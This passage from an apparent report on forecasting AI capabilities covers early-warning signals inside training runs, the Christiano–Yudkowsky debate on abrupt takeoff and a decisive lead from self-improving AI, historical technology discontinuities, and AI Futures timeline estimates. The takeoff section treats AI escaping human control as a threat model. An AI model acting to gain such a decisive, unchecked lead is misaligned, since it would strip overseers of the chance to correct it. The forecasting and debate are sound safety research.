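A forecaster who tracked only the probability of the right answers could see the same progress on three multiple-choice questions while the models' total score stayed at one out of three. Larger models get better at recognising plausible text in general, including plausible wrong answers, so predicting the score also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes. This may not apply to tasks where the model writes its own answer, because those tasks have no fixed list of wrong options.

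Wu and Lo address a different problem, the mixture of easy and hard questions in a test. They fit separate curves to the two groups, using only models below the threshold, and combine the results into a forecast for the whole test. In the invented scores used earlier to illustrate their work, the average stayed at 35% for the first three models, but scores on the hard questions had begun to improve by the third, which is a reason to expect the average to rise. With only the first two models, scores on the hard questions would still be falling, and there would be no such reason. Berti and colleagues caution that Wu and Lo studied multiple-choice tests and analysed models that already existed, so it is less certain how well the method can predict the performance of new ones.

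Another approach uses proxy tasks, which are easier tests whose results correlate with later success on a harder task. Berti and colleagues report strong correlations, but a forecaster has to choose the right proxy before knowing the results on the harder task.

### Warning signs inside a training run

If an ability depends on internal parts that form earlier, researchers can watch for those parts during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a simpler version, in which researchers learn the loss at which each class of ability tends to appear. Since loss follows a scaling law, they could then estimate when a future model would reach that loss. But they must first find the threshold, usually by observing a model that has already crossed it.

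Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether an internal sign gives useful warning. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and the rule raised an alarm when that head's score passed a fixed threshold.

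Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training run. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models learned induction. An alarm based on the training loss matched this order equally well but typically came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

Howe then fixed the rule before trying it on new runs. The rule predicted a 300-step interval, and induction appeared within it in all 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

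To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. A stricter rule, which also required some early improvement at copying repeated text, gave no false alarms.

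The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, more than doubled the number of steps between the alarm and the event. Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event, so he replaced the fixed lead with a ratio. Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means induction should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was right in all five new runs. The test was small, but Howe had specified it beforehand.

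Howe tested these forecasts more rigorously than the other researchers did, scoring them for lead time, accuracy and false alarms, but only for one simple ability in very small models. Researchers already knew which internal part to watch for induction, whereas Nanda's team could identify the signs of grokking only after analysing the finished network. For an ability such as planning a cyberattack, researchers may not know what to look for. A frontier developer also can't easily train dozens of versions of its model, some with the ability and some without, to calibrate an alarm.

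### Christiano and Yudkowsky on abrupt takeoff

How much these methods matter depends partly on whether powerful AI will arrive after weaker versions that serve as a warning. In September 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long written exchange on this question. They were discussing "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to abilities far beyond those of humans.

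Christiano expected continuous progress. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, and if many people want it, someone will build the worse version first. AI that is mediocre at AI research should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it. Companies compete hard for profitable improvements, so a single project is unlikely to find a huge one that all the others missed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, probably years before.

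Yudkowsky argued that AI that improves its own design creates a feedback loop unlike ordinary technological progress. The loop should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate enormously, because steady growth would require a precise balance between the gains and their rising difficulty. He also saw evidence of a threshold in human evolution, where small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities and rockets. He doubted that markets find every important idea, so one project might discover something the others had missed and gain a decisive lead.

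Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build rockets, so a modest change in the brain could have large side effects that had never been selected for. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly for useful intelligence, so they should find intermediate versions along the way. This weakens the comparison with evolution, but it assumes that the intermediate versions are useful enough for someone to build, and some technologies have no such versions, as half of a nuclear chain reaction is no use as a bomb.

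Christiano's "slow" takeoff is continuous but could still be extremely fast, just as a continuous burst of evolution can fit between two layers of rock. Proponents of both "slow" and "fast" takeoff expected rapid progress once AI could do research as well as humans. They disagreed about what would happen before then, and so about whether people could learn from weaker systems in time.

### How often technologies have jumped

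AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for evidence in the history of other technologies. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have predicted. This report calls that a trend break, since intermediate values may exist. The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* estimates that chess programs gained slightly more than five years of progress at once in 2007.

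When the group wrote that page, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and considered such jumps rare. Its later survey of 38 trends found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. One was the Paris Gun, a German First World War weapon that fired shells far higher than any earlier gun but had little military value. Another was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes were already faster than ships, but they could not set a record for the crossing until they had the range to complete it.

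We can't infer from the survey how common jumps are in general, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Palaeontologists introduced a similar bias when they published the fossil sequences that showed change. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for the survey's bias and estimated that about 24% of technologies had a discontinuity. Rohin Shah, another participant in the 2021 discussions, thought the figure for AI near human level should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Sempere's figure covers a jump at any point in a technology's history, while Shah's covers only a jump near human level.

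AI Impacts also excluded measures that go from zero to a positive number, because every new technology does this once. An emergent ability in the 2022 sense is close to that excluded case, since its score starts at zero or at the level of guessing. The survey is therefore better evidence about sudden changes in a broad index, such as the ECI, than about when a model will first succeed at a particular task.

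Ten years is also a very long time in AI. If the record ECI score normally rises by 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150, though the scale's zero has no special meaning. A jump worth six months of progress could make a dangerous task feasible before anyone had prepared for it, but AI Impacts would probably not count it as a discontinuity.

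### What the AI Futures forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of usefulness. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The group first estimated when this would happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, but it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

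In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

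The threshold in this calculation is a point on a smooth curve, with no jump. An error in the threshold has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date is only about four months later. If uplift minus one doubles every three and a half months instead of five, the date is six months earlier. In the full model, AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates, but still continuously.

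In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI assistance alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speedup that large a probability below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. If the 1.7 figure is right, the speedup was a break from the trend in their own model.

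All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Most of their methods extend a recent trend. A straight line through recent improvements in AI's research judgement reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because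 AI's influence grew more slowly in those runs.

These forecasts share Christiano's assumption that partly automated research comes before full automation. In surveys of Anthropic employees, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which supports that assumption. But if the intermediate stages last only months, people would have much less time to react than Christiano expected.

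The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on data from Anthropic and would be wrong together if its recent progress were exceptional. The group has also made errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, an estimate later revised to about 75%. In November, however, progress was faster than the group expected.

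### Naam's objection

Naam argues that forecasts of this kind overestimate the length of real tasks AI can do. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives the best models of 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes much of the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are less common in real research.

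When both measures cover the same models, the gap is smaller, a factor of 33 for OpenAI. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings. It would then reach a threshold roughly 15 to 22 months after the benchmark did, based on METR's two recent estimates of the doubling time, 89 and 131 days. If OpenAI's internal horizon kept growing more slowly than the extrapolation, as it did between June and October, the delay would lengthen.

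This is a strong objection to any forecast that treats a benchmark horizon as the length of work a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker against the November forecasts, which also use coding uplift and METR's evidence from inside Anthropic. Naam considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Anthropic has not published comparable data on its internal work, so outsiders can't check whether its models do better there than OpenAI's and Google's.
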